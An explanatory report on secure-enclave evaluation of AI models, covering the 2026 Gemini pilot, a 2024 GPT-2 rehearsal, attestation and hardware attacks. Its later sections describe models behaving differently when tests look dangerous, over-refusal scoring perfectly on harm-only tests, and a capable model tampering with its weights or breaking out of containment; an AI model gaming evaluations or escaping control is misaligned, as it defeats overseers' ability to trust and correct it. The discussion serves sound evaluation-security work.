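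A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Evaluators can read the code, compile it and compare hashes, or rely on somebody they trust to do so. If a cloud company substituted other software, a single honest person could expose the switch by rebuilding the published code and reporting that the hashes don't match.

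Before sending any prompts, the evaluator gives the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave it has just checked.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer for the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed source. An attestation shows only which program is running, and a genuine chip will produce a valid attestation even for a program that leaks all the data. Somebody therefore has to read the code. The operating system also has to block remote logins, because otherwise an administrator could change the program after the evaluator had checked it.

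### Hiding code as well as data

This setup protects one customer from a cloud company, but a model test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation and then sends in a balance.

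In the millionaires' problem, both parties can read the whole program. A developer and an evaluator may not want to share theirs, because the code that runs a model reveals how the developer designed it, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it grades the answers. But neither side wants a program it can't read to handle its secrets.

The proposed compromise is to let each side black out parts of its code. A language model's calculations are mostly simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, on big grids of numbers. Public libraries like PyTorch supply these operations, though the way a company combines them may be secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't send the prompts anywhere, even without knowing what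 it calculates.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. One prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the other prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gains no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
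4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange fake versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, with any parts blacked out.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code, sees the proof about the hidden parts, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.

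### The Gemini test

The AVERI test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection.

The pilot's prompts came from AILuminate, a test of whether a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons divides the test's 24,000 prompts into a practice set, which developers can request, and an official set, which it keeps private so that nobody can train on it. The pilot used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. They included requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime. Their writers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the prompts had not been widely seen even within the MLCommons working groups that set the grading rules.

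AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff grade them. This was unusual for the institute, which, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, tries to establish standards for audits rather than carry them out itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies should not "check their own homework" on safety.

Trask and colleagues don't report Gemini's safety score or the number of prompts, and they describe the Singapore test only as a set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The pilot is therefore evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. It also doesn't show whether a model behaves the same way inside an enclave as it does for ordinary customers. Running the AILuminate practice prompts in both settings would have given some idea. If 5% of answers were harmful in one setting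 and 10% in the other, 500 prompts in each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It was 13 months old when the trial was announced, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) had presented a successor in March. Still, its weights were a real trade secret, which no earlier trial of PySyft's enclave system had involved.

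### The rehearsal with GPT-2

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Both used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole design.

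| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot (AVERI test) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unreleased AILuminate prompts |
| Who brought the model | Anthropic | Google |
| Who brought the test | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, for MLCommons |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Main processor | AMD | Intel |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H100 |
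| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google, using Nvidia's tools for the graphics processor |

The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all the remaining time writing, reviewing and approving the code, even though none of them had anything at stake.

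### How much depended on Google

The 2024 arrangement was stronger in one respect, because neither side owned the cloud. In 2026, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer have too little reason to collude against the user. That is reasonable for most customers, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer, and the exercise was meant to hide the prompts from the developer.

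The paper acknowledges two further gaps. The first is that Google's own code for running Gemini included proprietary components. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all of the code and that syft-restrict could not limit all of it to approved functions. Gemini's server communicated with the rest of the software through a channel that works only within one machine. This makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't prove that the uninspected code could not send data out another way.

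The other gap was in verifying Google's operating system for enclaves. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical copy. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running a version Google had published, but could not independently confirm that this version came from the public source code.

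The prompts were still much safer than they would have been with an ordinary API, where they can leak into training data by accident. In the pilot, someone at Google would have had to obtain them deliberately, and there is no sign that anyone did. But the announcement says Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the paper supports, and it mentions none of these gaps. The detailed accounts also come from the participants, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

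If MLCommons trusts the enclave completely, it can put the prompts it used back into the reserve. Otherwise, it should treat them as semi-private.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attackers who can physically reach a server can also record the encrypted data passing between its processor and its memory. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) spent less than $1,000 building a device that does this. An earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. They used the device to recover a key behind Intel's attestations from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for programs running with no protection at all, and these programs passed Nvidia's checks too.

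The weakness is in how the chips encrypt memory. If a program stores the same data in the same place twice, the encrypted version is identical, so an observer can look for patterns. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says only a hardware change will fix this. Intel and AMD have issued advisories, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop.

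For most users this is tolerable. *TEE Anchor* points out that outsiders can't easily reach machines in a guarded data centre, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker also has to take over the core of the operating system. Neither obstacle would stop the company that owns the building and runs the machines. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory. Chuang and colleagues' results show that this claim is too confident, and the paper on the pilot doesn't discuss those results.

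Guards also don't protect against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip. The pilot used another manufacturer's chip, so that attack doesn't directly apply to it.

Running the test on a third company's cloud would remove the worst conflict, since the operator would have little use for the prompts. But the developer would have to trust that company with its weights, and for Google the obvious candidates are competitors. A cloud run by a government or a university might suit both sides better, if it had the right hardware.

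### Is "double-blind" the right name?

In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the treatment and who received a placebo, which keeps their hopes and expectations from influencing the results. The Gemini pilot was not blinded in this way, because AVERI's staff knew whose model they were grading. A grader who thought well or badly of Google could have judged borderline answers more generously or more harshly. AVERI could have blinded the graders by mixing in answers from other companies' models and removing the names.

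Trask and colleagues also use the term "mutual secrecy", which describes the pilot better than "double-blind". Readers who take "double-blind" in its medical sense will think the result had a protection against bias that it didn't have.

The pilot's claim to be first also needs qualifying. Three weeks before Google's announcement, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that the hospital testing platform MedPerf could evaluate medical models on Google's enclaves without exposing the patient data or the model's code. The pilot can therefore claim to be first only for the kind of model it tested.

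### Lawyers, reviewers and larger models

Nvidia's own tests found that encryption slows its H100 by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code. They don't say how many hours the pilot took, but OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their help. A government institute testing ten models from ten companies might have to repeat this work ten times.

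They would eventually like something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection, an idea from participants in the 2024 trial. It would save a lot of time, but it could also hide what an evaluator most needs to know. In the Gemini pilot, a padlock would have looked the same whether or not AVERI had been able to inspect all of Google's code.

The other difficulty is the model's size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which would take at least 13 H100s. Nvidia's newer systems can encrypt the connections between several graphics processors in one machine, but the largest models may need many machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried. After the 2024 trial, they also warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a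 model's design, even if the messages were unreadable.

A commercial project suggests that companies can run enclaves as an everyday service. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a system with Apple, with help from Intel and Nvidia, to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute on similar technology. The system is meant to protect Apple users' requests, so it doesn't need a suspicious evaluator to agree to every test.

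### What an enclave cannot fix

An enclave keeps test data private but doesn't show whether the test is any good. For example, it would not have exposed the errors in FrontierMath. A safety test can also reward the wrong behaviour. If it counts only harmful answers, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

The attestation also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the same model it sells. The evaluator can't see the weights or, in some cases, all of the code, so a company could upload a more cautious version. Limiting the hidden code to approved functions wouldn't prevent this, because a program can switch between two models using only ordinary arithmetic. Meta's special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena shows that the concern is realistic. Comparing the enclave's answers with the public product's answers to the same harmless prompts would catch a crude substitution,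 but not a model that behaved differently only when a request looked dangerous.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during cybersecurity tests. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or testing software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would need more than the checks described above, which measure software as it loads. They warn elsewhere that an administrator could change a program after the enclave had issued its report, and a model that broke out of its restrictions might be able to do the same.

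### Adoption so far

By early December 2026, no other AI developer appeared to have announced a test of this kind on one of its secret models. That isn't surprising after only three months, since each test requires so much negotiation.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could gather reliable evidence about AI systems without full access to them. Besides enclaves, they considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, and recomputation, in which someone repeats part of the computation to check it.

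The US government may be the method's most promising user. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement to use PySyft. NIST wants evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and says the work will inform voluntary standards. Those standards could require safeguards the Gemini pilot lacked, such as a cloud and an attestation service that don't belong to the company whose model is being tested.
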